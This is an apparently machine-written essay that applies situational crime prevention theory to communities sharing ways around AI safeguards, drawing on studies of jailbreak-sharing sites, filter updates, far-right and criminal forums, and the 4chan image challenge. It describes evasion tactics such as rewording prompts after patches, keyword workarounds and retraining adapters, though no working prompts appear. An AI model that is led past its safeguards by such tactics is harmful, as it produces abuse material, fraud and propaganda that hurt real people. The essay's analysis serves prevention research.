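# Situational crime prevention and the online communities that share ways around AI safeguards

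## The communities, the safeguards and the theory of crime opportunity

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. The companies that run them forbid certain uses, such as writing scam messages or making sexual pictures of real people, and take measures to prevent them. Some users look for ways around these measures, and some of those users share what they find in technique-sharing communities on forums, chat servers, channels and websites. These communities raise a question that criminologists have studied since the 1970s, which is how far the immediate situation, rather than a person's character or upbringing, decides whether someone breaks a rule. Situational crime prevention grew out of that research. It tries to reduce offending by changing the situation so that an offence takes more effort, carries more risk, brings less reward, or is harder to provoke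 or excuse.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure by a model's provider that stops the model from producing forbidden content. A hosted service such as ChatGPT can apply several to the same request. Users usually need an account, and they agree to the provider's usage policy when they open one. An input filter, often a smaller model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, can block a request before the main model processes it. The provider also trains the main model to decline certain requests. An output filter then checks the answer and can cut it off. The provider's staff or software can also search the logs for accounts that repeatedly test the safeguards, and warn, restrict or close them. Filters and training act on a single request or conversation, while account rules cover a user's behavior across many requests. Not every provider uses all of these safeguards.

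A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) similarly describes jailbreaking as prompting that gets around safeguards to draw out responses that violate usage policies. Both definitions depend on the provider's policy, so the same image can be the product of a jailbreak on one service and an ordinary result on another. A provider can also change whether an image counts as the product of a jailbreak by changing its policy.

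People can also use AI to cause harm without jailbreaking it. In early 2026, users of Grok's image generator made sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. Grok's owner had promoted the service as having very few restrictions on sexual content. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) use the case to distinguish harms that take specialist effort from harms that a public model makes possible "out of the box". Research on jailbreaks covers only the harms that take specialist effort.

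Open-weight models are a special case because anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's supervision, filters or account rules. Only the model's training remains as a safeguard, and users can alter that training with an adapter (often called a LoRA), a small add-on file that changes what the model can generate. Making one takes only consumer-grade hardware. The earlier research that Hughes and colleagues review describes open-weight models as less well guarded and more prone to abuse.

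### Who takes part

Hughes and colleagues describe a growing range of "legitimate, quasi-legitimate, and criminal communities" whose members share prompts and trade retrained models. These members have quite different aims.

Hobbyists treat a safeguard as a puzzle. The text they extract is often trivial, and many have no use for it. Researchers at universities and security firms break models to measure or report weaknesses. Other users, such as a novelist writing a murder scene or a nurse with a blunt question about overdoses, have a lawful task and are annoyed when the model refuses to help.

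The harm done by people who make sexual images varies much more widely. Some want pictures of invented adults, others make images of real people without their consent, and others make child sexual abuse material. Hughes and colleagues cite research on abuse communities that retrain models with adapters, partly to suit their purposes and partly to get around restrictions at the source. Fraudsters want phishing emails, fake profiles and scripts for romance scams. Extremists may look for propaganda or help planning violence.

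Some counts exist for the fraudsters and other cybercriminals. Hughes and colleagues searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022 and December 2025 that matched AI-related words. Software then sorted the threads by topic. Eleven topics concerned AI, one of them jailbreaks and "WormGPT", a jailbroken model advertised to criminals, and the monthly count never passed 100 threads. The true figures must be higher, because the software left many threads unsorted. It failed to place 43.7% of those on a set of AI boards that the researchers used as a check. Even so, jailbreaking looks like a minor subject on these forums. Most of the AI use that the researchers found involved mainstream, legitimate products, and it mattered most in trades that were already automated, such as search-engine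 spam, social media bots and some romance scams.

Techniques can pass between these groups. A technique that a hobbyist posts for amusement works just as well for a fraudster who copies it, and the hobbyist may never find out.

### Breaking a contract and breaking a law

Most jailbreaking breaches a contract but breaks no law. Someone who gets a chatbot to write an obscene limerick has violated the terms of service, and the provider may close the account, but in general no statute makes it an offence to obtain text that a company does not want its product to write.

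Criminal law applies mainly to the output and what people do with it. Child sexual abuse material is illegal to make or possess in most countries, and many of them extend the ban to generated images. A growing number also punish making or sharing intimate images of real adults without consent. Fraud is a crime whether a person or a model drafted the letter. Computer-misuse law is less settled. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have, but in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to information does not exceed their authorisation merely by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, a subscriber who talks a model past its rules has probably done little more than breach the terms of service. The same reasoning does not cover a user who logs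 in with stolen credentials or extracts other customers' data.

A theory of crime can still apply, because this family of theories is about how people respond to temptation, difficulty and the chance of being caught, and has little to do with statutes. Some of the best evidence for it has nothing to do with crime, since researchers cannot ethically create opportunities for burglary to see who takes them. POP Center's *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps* (2016), a manual for police analysts, describes experiments on other kinds of dishonesty. In the 1920s, experimenters gave children the chance to cheat on tests, to lie about the cheating, and to steal coins from puzzles. Others scattered stamped, addressed letters in the street, some with money inside, and counted how many were posted. Most subjects took some of the opportunities to be dishonest, including people who generally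 resisted temptation.

The manual also cites suicide in England and Wales. About half of the people who killed themselves in 1958 used domestic gas, which then contained carbon monoxide. Over the next two decades, suppliers switched to gas without it for reasons unrelated to suicide. Deaths by gas fell to almost none, and total suicides fell from 5,298 in 1958 to 3,816 in 1976, so most of those deaths did not shift to another method. If opportunity affects an act as deeply motivated as suicide, it plausibly affects idle rule-breaking too.

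The manual warns against generalising from minor transgressions to robbery or car theft. That warning has less force for ordinary jailbreaking, since getting around a chatbot's safeguards is much closer to cheating on a test than to robbing a bank, but it applies fully to the abusers and the committed fraudsters. In what follows, "offender" is the theory's name for a role, and a hobbyist who fills it has usually committed no offence.

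### Routine activity theory and the crime triangle

In 1979 the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson pointed to daily routines to explain why crime in the United States had risen between 1947 and 1974, a period of growing prosperity. Poverty and unemployment did not explain the rise well, but more people were spending the day away from home, leaving houses empty, and shops were selling more goods that were both valuable and easy to carry. Cohen and Felson's routine activity theory says that a crime happens only when a likely offender and a suitable target meet where no capable guardian is present.

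Cohen and Felson took the likely offender for granted because they thought ordinary greed and selfishness were motive enough. A target can be a person or a thing. A capable guardian is any person or system whose presence discourages an offence, such as a neighbour, a lock or an alarm. They described a target's suitability using four properties: value, inertia (how hard it is to move), visibility and accessibility. A popular hosted model is a very suitable target by these criteria. Its output can be valuable, text is easy to move, the service is well known, and an email address is often enough to get access.

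Later criminologists turned the three elements into the crime triangle. Its inner sides are offender, target and place, and an outer triangle adds a controller for each. The guardian protects the target. The handler knows the offender well enough to restrain them, as a parent, friend or teacher might. The place manager runs the place, such as a bar owner or a bus driver. According to POP Center, when a crime is under way, all three inner elements must be present and all three controllers must be weak or absent. POP Center's *The Problem Analysis Triangle* also includes non-physical places, such as cyberspace.

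On a model service, the user is the likely offender and the model is the target. The provider is the guardian, acting through its filters and staff, and also the place manager, since it decides who may have an account. A forum's owner and moderators are the place managers of the forum, where users learn the technique before they try it. Handlers are harder to find. An employer or a friend might act as one, but an anonymous user's closest contacts may be fellow members of the community, who are more likely to encourage the user than to object.

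The theory fits these communities imperfectly in two ways that matter for prevention. First, the target is the model, which is seldom the victim. When someone makes a sexual image of a classmate, the classmate is the one harmed, and when a hobbyist gets a model to write a rude poem, there may be no victim. Second, the target is also a guardian, because the model is trained to refuse some requests. A burglar who gets past a lock still has to avoid the neighbours, but a user who defeats the training of an open-weight model on a home computer faces no other guardian.

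The triangle also helps sort problems by which controller is failing. John Eck and William Spelman proposed three types. In a "wolf" problem, the same offender attacks different targets in different places, as when one persistent abuser tries model after model. In a "duck" problem, many people attack the same target, such as a popular chatbot with a known weakness. A "den" problem occurs in a poorly managed place where different offenders and targets keep meeting. An unmoderated forum comes close, although its members mostly meet each other rather than targets. Pure cases are rare, but a provider that faces mainly ducks will get more from repairing its model than from chasing individuals. Chasing individuals may work better against wolves.

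Researchers disagree about how well the theory works online. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* (2022) notes inconsistent findings on whether the theory explains who becomes a victim of cybercrime. Fewer studies have examined whether it explains who breaks a service's rules.

### When an attempt pays

Routine activity theory describes the circumstances of an offence. The rational-choice perspective, which Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish developed in the 1980s, deals with the decision. Its name suggests careful planners, but it assumes only that people act for some benefit to themselves, often in haste, with poor information and plenty of mistakes. A simple formula captures the idea. An attempt pays when

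(chance of success × value) − effort − (chance of detection × penalty) > 0

A hypothetical user values a forbidden output at 10 on an arbitrary scale. On the same scale, the effort of an attempt counts as 2 and losing the account as 20. Half of all attempts succeed, and the chance of detection is 0.05. The expected net benefit is 5 − 2 − 1 = +2, so the user tries. If the provider improves its filters and the chance of success drops to 0.1, the net benefit becomes 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, and a user who knows this does not try.

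If only one of the starting values changes, the attempt stops being worthwhile once the chance of success falls below 0.3. Alternatively, the provider would have to triple the chance of catching the user, from 0.05 to 0.15, or double the effort required, from 2 to 4.

The same sum also shows the effect of a community that shares techniques. Suppose the filters have cut the chance of success to 0.1, and then one member posts a technique that works half the time and takes only 0.5 in effort to copy. For everyone who reads the post, the sum is now 5 − 0.5 − 1 = +3.5, which is higher than before the provider improved anything.

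Values also differ between groups. A fraudster who expects 100 from the output still has a net gain at a success rate of 0.1 (0.1 × 100 − 2 − 1 = 7). A hobbyist may barely fit the formula, because for someone who enjoys the puzzle, the effort is part of the reward. A measure that stops most annoyed users might not stop either of them.

Users act on the chance of success or detection that they perceive. POP Center points out that offenders often carry on despite covert enforcement because they do not notice that the risk has risen. It also retells a story from the criminologist Martin Gill, who asked an experienced offender in prison whether he had expected to be caught. The man thought it a stupid question, since he would not have committed the crime if he had expected that. In the formula, his estimate of the chance of detection was roughly zero, so multiplying it by a heavier penalty would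 have made no difference.

### The five strategies

Clarke and his colleagues sorted the practical measures into strategies, which now number five. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) matches each strategy to measures against cybercrime in general. The right-hand column below adds an example for a deployed model.

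| Strategy | Example against cybercrime, from Ife and colleagues | Example for a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Automatic software patches | Filters on both requests and answers |
| Increase the risk | Identity checks for money transfers | Log reviews that link repeated probing to an account |
| Reduce the rewards | Backups, so that victims need not pay a ransom | Watermarks that mark images as generated |
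| Reduce provocations | Quick removal of abusive content | Fewer refusals of harmless requests |
| Remove excuses | Clear, enforced rules on social networks | A short notice of the relevant rule when a user nears it |

The first three strategies correspond to terms in the formula. Better filters raise the effort and lower the chance of success, log reviews raise the chance of detection, and a watermark lowers the value of a fake to someone who needs it to pass as real. The formula has no term for provocations or excuses, which reflects the history of the list. Clarke's 1992 version had twelve techniques, according to the Criminology Wiki, and the 1997 version had sixteen, after he and Ross Homel added a category for removing excuses. That category extended the list to offences such as tax evasion and traffic violations, which people with no criminal career often commit.

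Cornish and Clarke (2003) expanded the list to 25 techniques in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, a reply to Richard Wortley. Wortley had argued that situations do more than offer opportunities, and that some of their features, which he called precipitators, prompt or provoke people who had no prior wish to offend. Cornish and Clarke accepted part of the argument and added a column called "reduce provocations", but they doubted that it would matter much for serious crime. Their default is the predatory offender, who arrives ready to offend and weighs only risk, effort and reward. They contrasted this type with the mundane offender, who has scruples and needs an excuse, and the provoked offender. They thought the newer techniques work mainly on beginners and on people whose readiness to offend is provisional.

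Cornish and Clarke did not want attention to marginal offenders to distract from serious crime. In technique-sharing communities, though, the people they treated as marginal may be numerous. The annoyed user, who has a ready excuse ("it's only a story"), is almost by definition a mundane offender, while the committed fraudster fits the default type, the predatory offender. A provider therefore has some reason to use all five strategies, since any one of them is less likely to work on everybody.

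### How much anyone has tested online

Situational crime prevention has decades of evaluations offline but few online. *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes* (Ho, Ko and Mazerolle, 2022) reviews 352 articles from computer science, criminal justice and criminology. It reports that most of the research uses only a few of the 25 techniques, and that researchers rarely explain how a given technique is meant to reduce the opportunity for a given crime. Without that explanation, a null result is hard to interpret, because the technique may have failed or may have addressed an opportunity that offenders were not using.

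Even less of the evidence meets a stricter standard. *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a factsheet from NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute, covers only studies that measured cybercrime before and after an intervention and had a comparable control group. Only experiments with warning banners qualified. These banners are short on-screen messages that tell a visitor, for instance, that someone is watching. In the hacking experiments, researchers set up decoy computers, waited for intruders, and showed them different banners at random. The banners seemed to shorten the intrusions, but their effect on the number of intrusions was mixed. Other studies evaluated antivirus software and employee monitoring, but none met the standard.

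Success offline is also an uncertain guide to success online, where offenders can change course much more easily. Ife and colleagues describe moving a criminal operation to a new internet address as effectively free, which makes displacement (the shift of blocked offending to another place, target or method) a greater concern than it is for burglary.

The most direct evidence in this literature about generative models is observational. Hughes and colleagues coded more than 3,000 forum threads by hand, one of them read some 20,000 further discussions, and they later added a sample that runs to July 2026. They report encouraging signs that safeguards are helping to keep new AI-related harms from growing. But the study lacked a comparison group of forums whose members had access to models without safeguards, and they attribute part of the effect to saturated criminal markets, so they cannot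 tell from their data how much of it is due to the safeguards.

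## How members find, refine and pass on techniques

Most shared techniques begin with one user who notices that a model has answered something it should have refused. The user posts the input, and other members try it and report whether it works. If it does, someone improves it and others copy it to more sites. Eventually the provider changes the model or its filters, the technique stops working, and members begin asking for a new one. Many techniques never spread because no one else adopts them.

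The fullest evidence on how members find, refine and pass on jailbreaks dates from 2022 and 2023, when most people who posted them were targeting ChatGPT. Newer studies cover particular groups, such as far-right users and cybercriminals, who want jailbreaks for very different reasons than hobbyists do.

### Noticing a failure

Trying to get past a refusal is fairly common. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week in mid-2024. About a quarter had tried to make the chatbot produce something it had at first refused. Their motives were split about evenly between entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting the information. Weekly users made up 36% of the adults screened for the survey, so roughly one UK adult in eleven may have tried this. However,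 the question was broad and presumably counted many people who only reworded their request. Far fewer people go on to study how to get past refusals or publish what they find.

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who looked for ways around AI safeguards. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They approached the people who were most active in online discussions and asked each for further names. The group included security testers, professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

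Most participants attacked models for fun or out of curiosity, in their own time. One described starting with an idle question and then spending an hour or two on trial and error. Outside the professional teams, a typical attempt took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Many also worried about the harm models might do, and one wanted the public to see that a clever opponent could defeat the safeguards immediately. Some did it for work or hoped it would lead to a job, and many mentioned the credit they got for a good post.

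The participants had no agreed name for the activity. "Prompt engineering" was the most common answer, from six people. Others called it hacking, gaming or red teaming, a military term for playing the enemy to find weaknesses in one's own defences. Three others chose scrying, alchemy and spellcasting. The magical names reflect how these people learned. They often could not explain why an input worked, so they relied on intuition and on what had worked before. One participant rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what a tool does, and preferred "pile of powders and potions".

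Most participants kept no organised record of their prompts, although many thought they should. Much of the community's knowledge was scattered across screenshots, chat groups and personal notes. This made the few people who collected and explained examples unusually useful to others, including the companies' own testers, who also built their methods partly from Twitter posts. Participants were careful about credit. One blogger who had compiled many examples insisted that other people had discovered most of them. Inie and colleagues call the activity a team effort for this reason, even though most participants belonged to no formal team.

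The participants said they meant no harm, and Inie and colleagues made the absence of malice part of their definition of the activity. That definition fits the people they interviewed, but it cannot show how common good intentions are. They recruited people who published openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. The interviews are good evidence about hobbyists and researchers but provide very little about abusers or fraudsters.

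### Posting and testing

Once someone posts a technique, other members can check it. On JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, members did this by voting. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), users submitted prompts, which the site published after brief vetting. Members voted a prompt up if it worked and down if it failed, and they could change their vote at any time. The site listed the prompts with the most net votes first, so a newcomer could find the community's favourite without reading any discussion. However, a highly ranked prompt that had stopped working would keep its position until enough voters came back to change their votes.

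*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that members on Reddit and Discord also often used the comments under shared jailbreaks to discuss whether they worked. These comments save later readers, including those who contribute nothing, from wasting effort on jailbreaks that don't work.

### Who does the improving

Shen and colleagues also recorded who was posting. They collected 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 from 14 sources: three subreddits (including r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which has since closed), six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. They classed 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on labels that the platforms' users had applied. These came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts kept producing and improving jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and averaged nine each.

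Based on these figures, the 28 persistent accounts were only 3.5% of all accounts but made about 252 jailbreaks (28 × 9), or 18% of the total. The table assumes that each one-time poster contributed a single prompt.

| Accounts | Number | Share of accounts | Jailbreaks | Share of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted once | 632 | 79% | 632 | 45% |
| Posted more than once, but not for over 100 days | 143 | 18% | about 440 | 31% |
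| Active for over 100 days | 28 | 3.5% | about 252 | 18% |
| No account recorded | – | – | 81 | 6% |

The last row consists of 79 prompts from JailbreakChat and two from a public dataset. The persistent members' share was higher if they also wrote many of those prompts, and higher still if some of them used several accounts. But the average of nine may count some prompts twice, since members often posted the same jailbreak in more than one place.

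This concentration is modest. If someone had removed all 28 persistent accounts at the start, about four-fifths of the jailbreaks would still have appeared. One-time posters alone supplied two and a half times as many as those 28 accounts. The case for a provider to pursue the most active members therefore has to rest on quality or influence, for instance if their prompts worked better or if other members copied them more. Shen and colleagues did not compare success rates by type of account, so their study does not show whether that case holds.

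The concentration of jailbreak posting also varied widely between communities. On one Discord server, three accounts posted all 61 jailbreaks, while on r/ChatGPT, the largest ChatGPT subreddit, 147 accounts posted 176. Removing three members would have eliminated every jailbreak on the Discord server but had little effect on the subreddit.

The targets, by contrast, were concentrated. On FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website that asked users which model a prompt was for, about 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. In crime triangle terms, this was mostly a "duck" problem, with many people attacking the same model.

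The most prolific account does look more like a "wolf". It refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days in 2023, and it quickly adapted them to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

The evidence that members improve techniques is less clear than their own accounts suggest. In Shen and colleagues' data, the average jailbreak was one and a half times as long as an ordinary prompt, and jailbreaks grew longer over the year, especially when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. But length correlated only weakly with success (0.156), a result that could easily be due to chance, so the text members added may have made no difference.

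Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They gathered more than two million real chatbot conversations, including some from security conferences and from a site where people shared their wildest exchanges. They then measured the complexity of about 104,000 of them in a dozen ways, such as variety of vocabulary and how far software could compress the text. Those they classed as jailbreak attempts were barely more complex than ordinary conversations, with a negligible difference in 33 of the 36 comparisons. They conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of sophistication, and that the usual picture of an escalating arms race is wrong.

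That conclusion goes beyond the data. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if it rated the model's replies as toxic too. This measure would count an insult but miss a polite, carefully built request for help with fraud. The finding is reasonable evidence that people can get a chatbot to write offensive text without much sophistication, but we can learn little from it about the smaller number of people who want something more dangerous.

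### Copying to other sites

In 2023, jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. Shen and colleagues traced this by grouping jailbreaks with similar wording into 131 families, which they call "communities" although they are groups of texts, not people. About 91% of the families contained fewer than nine jailbreaks, and these small families typically involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. On average, the 11 larger families reached seven sources, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

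Shen and colleagues plausibly suggest that the larger families spread because they worked, but this is probably only part of the explanation. In their tests on GPT-3.5, 129 jailbreaks from the smaller families succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 69% for the larger families. Many obscure jailbreaks evidently worked about as well as the famous ones but never caught on.

Some members did not want their techniques to spread. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites, because members had asked each other in Discord comments not to post the prompts on public platforms, where they expected someone to detect them. Publishing a technique brings credit and more testers, but it also brings the technique to the provider's attention. A technique that stays in a private channel may work for longer, though fewer people can use it.

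Most sharing moved from Reddit and Discord to websites during the year. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together carried between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites carried more than 75%, and FlowGPT became the largest single source in the collection, with 405 jailbreaks. FlowGPT users had begun to publish jailbreaks packaged with a model as ready-made services. Visitors no longer had to copy anything, so an attempt took almost no effort.

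*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) monitored public English-language platforms from January to May 2025 and collected 198 distinct prompts. Discord supplied 42.9% of them, Reddit 31.3%, the code-sharing site GitHub 18.2%, and security forums 7.6%. Discord and Reddit were evidently still important, and GitHub had not been among the sources in the 2023 study. However, these shares depend on which platforms were monitored. The paper does not list prompt-sharing websites like FlowGPT among them, so its figures cannot show whether the 2023 move to such sites lasted. The figures also record where the monitoring software found each prompt, which its author may have used in a private channel long before.

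### When a technique stops working

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed already took it for granted that techniques expire, and some saw approaches stop working from one week to the next. Shen and colleagues measured this by putting 390 questions to three dated versions of GPT-3.5, with and without a jailbreak, and counting how often the model gave a real answer. The questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, ranging from malware to legal advice. The researchers used 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 larger families, and then repeated the test with the 129 jailbreaks from smaller families.

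| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | With a jailbreak from a larger family | With a jailbreak from a smaller family |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 64% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 61% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 16% |

The June update made almost no difference, but the November update sharply reduced the success of most jailbreaks. About 71% of the 55 prompts now succeeded less than 10% of the time, including those that had previously worked best. The first column shows that the model answered plain questions as often as before, so OpenAI had not made it stricter about the subjects themselves. A user who added a well-known jailbreak was now much less likely to get an answer than one who simply asked. The model also refused to do simple arithmetic when the request included one of the old jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard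 that recognised the jailbreaks.

Members can get around a safeguard that recognises known prompts by changing the prompts. When Shen and colleagues altered the wording automatically, the average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. Beating a prompt's previous score usually took fewer than ten tries. Three jailbreaks from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes, perhaps because OpenAI had never come across them. The update made existing techniques much less effective overall, but members could still make new ones.

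In a large set of dated ChatGPT conversations, Creo and colleagues found that users' messages stayed about as toxic over time, while the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. But Shen and colleagues found almost no change in the success of shared jailbreaks that same month. Both results could be true, because the studies measured different things. An update can make a model less likely to produce offensive text in everyday use and still leave it open to people who copy a prompt from a forum.

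This evidence doesn't show exactly how long a technique keeps working. Shen and colleagues report that one of the five most effective jailbreaks had been online for more than 240 days, but a post can stay up long after the technique has failed. They had only three versions to compare, so they could establish only that most of the jailbreaks stopped working sometime between the June and November versions. OpenAI has since replaced these models several times, but the difference between the two updates is still instructive, because one left techniques working for months and the other disabled most of them at once.

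### How far-right users organise their learning

When a technique stops working, hobbyists get a new puzzle, but people who want the output have their work interrupted and turn to the group for help. Molas and Lopes (2024), in *Say it's only fictional*, a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, studied how far-right users do this. They read discussions on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit from late 2023 to the summer of 2024, and selected 337 relevant messages, comments and images. The harm in this case is racist, antisemitic and conspiratorial propaganda, much of it legal.

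A member typically began by asking the group which tool could produce a certain kind of image or song, or how to get round a new restriction. Others replied with tools they had already tried. If nobody had an answer, several members tested variations together, commented on each other's results and voted with emojis on which approach to use. Some members complained that older methods no longer worked, and others offered replacements. One promised a way past an image generator's filter in "5-10 tries".

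Members banned by a provider told the others what they had typed, how long the ban lasted and how they had carried on elsewhere. Other users can therefore learn from one member's ban what the provider will not allow. Some members told others not to share prompts openly and moved the details to private messages. Others asked someone else to make the content for them, occasionally for a few dollars, which kept their own accounts safe.

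Much of this resembles the hobbyists' informal teamwork, but the motive is different. Inie and colleagues' participants cared about discovery and who deserved the credit. The members Molas and Lopes describe are united by a common cause and use the technique only as a means of producing propaganda. Making jailbreaking less fun or less prestigious would probably do little to discourage such a group. Molas and Lopes chose their examples by hand from discussions that mentioned AI, so they can show that these practices exist but not how common they are.

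### Curiosity and doubt on criminal forums

Cybercriminals have financial reasons to adopt useful techniques quickly. To find out whether they do, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette used diffusion-of-innovation theory in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (2026). Everett Rogers developed the theory in the early 1960s to explain how new ideas spread through a group. In Rogers's account, a person hears of an innovation, forms an opinion of it, decides whether to adopt it, uses it, and then confirms or reverses the decision. A small group of innovators adopts first, followed by respected early adopters whose opinion sways the majority. People adopt sooner when an innovation has a clear advantage and when they can try it and see others using it.

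A jailbreak is easy to try, so one might expect rapid adoption under the theory. Dupont and colleagues used a security company's search tool to find discussions of malicious AI use on criminal forums between January and July 2025. The tool returned 12,707 threads, and after reading summaries, they kept 163 from 21 forums, with 2,264 messages by 1,661 contributors. They left out threads about sexual images, so the harms discussed are mainly fraud, phishing and malware.

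Getting around safeguards accounted for 12.8% of the themes that Dupont and colleagues coded. Members explained general principles, posted ready-made prompts and compared models, often describing DeepSeek as easy to jailbreak and Claude as difficult. One member offered to pay for a technique that worked on Claude. Some reposted academic papers on new methods and wondered whether the methods would be useful for crime, so researchers who publish a technique also supply these forums. The staff of at least one forum encouraged the exchange. In March 2025, members of Exploit.in, a forum for experienced offenders, asked for a section on AI, and the staff created one.

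Members also had many doubts about AI, and such concerns made up 17.6% of the themes. Some thought its criminal uses were mostly hype, or that it wrote poor code. Others warned that providers monitor conversations and cooperate with the police. Several dismissed the "criminal" models on sale as scams or as ordinary chatbots with a jailbreak added. Dupont and colleagues conclude that in early 2025 malicious use was still at a stage of "experimental curiosity", limited to a small core of innovators. The Cambridge study of cybercrime forums, which used a much larger archive, also found that jailbreaking was a minor subject.

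The study applies Rogers's theory more than it tests it. Dupont and colleagues sorted what people said by his stages, but they did not follow individuals from first hearing of AI to using it, and seven months is too short to trace an adoption curve. Forum talk is also an imperfect guide to behaviour, because some contributors were probably undercover analysts and skilled offenders may keep their best techniques to themselves.

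However, the theory suggests a way to intervene. Dupont and colleagues propose that criminologists study "change retardants", which are anything that slows the spread of an innovation, such as contradictory information, publicised failures or the fear of arrest. They also advise the police to identify the innovators and the "champions" who promote new tools, and concentrate limited resources on them.

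The pattern of participation complicates that advice. Contributors to these threads wrote an average of only 1.4 messages each, and in the 2023 data most jailbreaks came from people outside the persistent core. Removing a few prominent members would make sense if the others rely on them to judge which techniques are worth using, as Rogers's theory implies, but it would achieve much less if newcomers can find and test techniques without them. None of these studies tracked what happened to a community after its most active members were gone.

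## How contests, bounties and status reward circumvention

Finding a new jailbreak can take an afternoon, and publishing it brings it to the provider's attention. People who publish anyway usually get something in return. Some communities make circumvention a game, some sites let users pay for results, and in many places the main reward is a good reputation among other members.

| | Play | Payment | Reputation |
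|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Challenges on a message board | Bounties on a model-sharing site | Votes, credit and followings |
| Who sets the goal | Whoever starts the challenge | The user who offers the money | Members who ask for things, and makers who choose what to answer |
| How anyone judges success | Whether the forbidden output appears | The requester picks a winner | Votes, compliments and repeat requests |
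| What the winner gets | Praise and the fun of winning | Site currency | Standing, and sometimes paying customers |
| What others can copy | The wording, if the winner shares it | Often an adapter | Prompts and technical advice |

One person can win contests, collect bounties and gain status. Most of the evidence concerns people who make sexual images of real women without their consent, a group that does far more harm than the hobbyists who trade text jailbreaks. AI companies run contests too, but they pay people to report weaknesses.

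### The daily challenges on 4chan

In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced them to 4chan, a message board where most people post anonymously. According to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*, 4chan users had held daily competitions for weeks to find words and phrases that would get past the filters of commercial image generators. They wanted sexual images of famous women, including singers and politicians, and Swift was not their most frequent target.

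The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) describes a thread that encouraged users to evade the safeguards of OpenAI's DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator. Participants were told to share tips and wished good luck. The article mentions no judge or prize, but users who produced a successful image received compliments and requests for the prompt. One user complained that a prompt had produced a celebrity in a swimsuit when they wanted her naked.

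The first explicit image of Swift appeared in the thread on 6 January. According to The New York Times, the images reached the messaging app Telegram 11 days later and X the day after that. They reached a mass audience on 24 January. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* cites reporters who had seen the same images a day earlier in a Telegram group devoted to abusive pictures of women. One post on X stayed up for about 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for several days. The people who made the images made them for a small audience, and much of the harm came later from users who had no part in the game.

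The reports differ slightly on which tool made the fake Taylor Swift images. Platformer attributes them to Designer, a free Microsoft tool that ran on an OpenAI model. OpenAI told CBS News, for *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*, that nobody had made them with ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, but that denial would not cover Designer.

Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, said that the "challenge" of getting around safeguards motivated the community, and that its members saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". If she is right, some of them preferred beating a commercial filter to using an unfiltered tool, which would have offered no such challenge. But it is unclear from the published accounts how many members felt this way, and some may simply have put up with the filter to get better pictures. Designer was free, and Platformer predicted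 that open-source tools would soon make more realistic images, which implies that they did not yet do so. The user who complained about the swimsuit, for example, evidently cared about the picture.

The motive for bypassing a filter matters for prevention, because removing the filter would delight people who want the picture but make those who want the puzzle lose interest.

### What Microsoft changed, and with what effect

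Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story gaining attention, according to Platformer. It then added more protections to Designer, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. The company also warned that users who repeatedly tried to break its rules could lose access. Its statements to reporters did not specify which filters it had changed.

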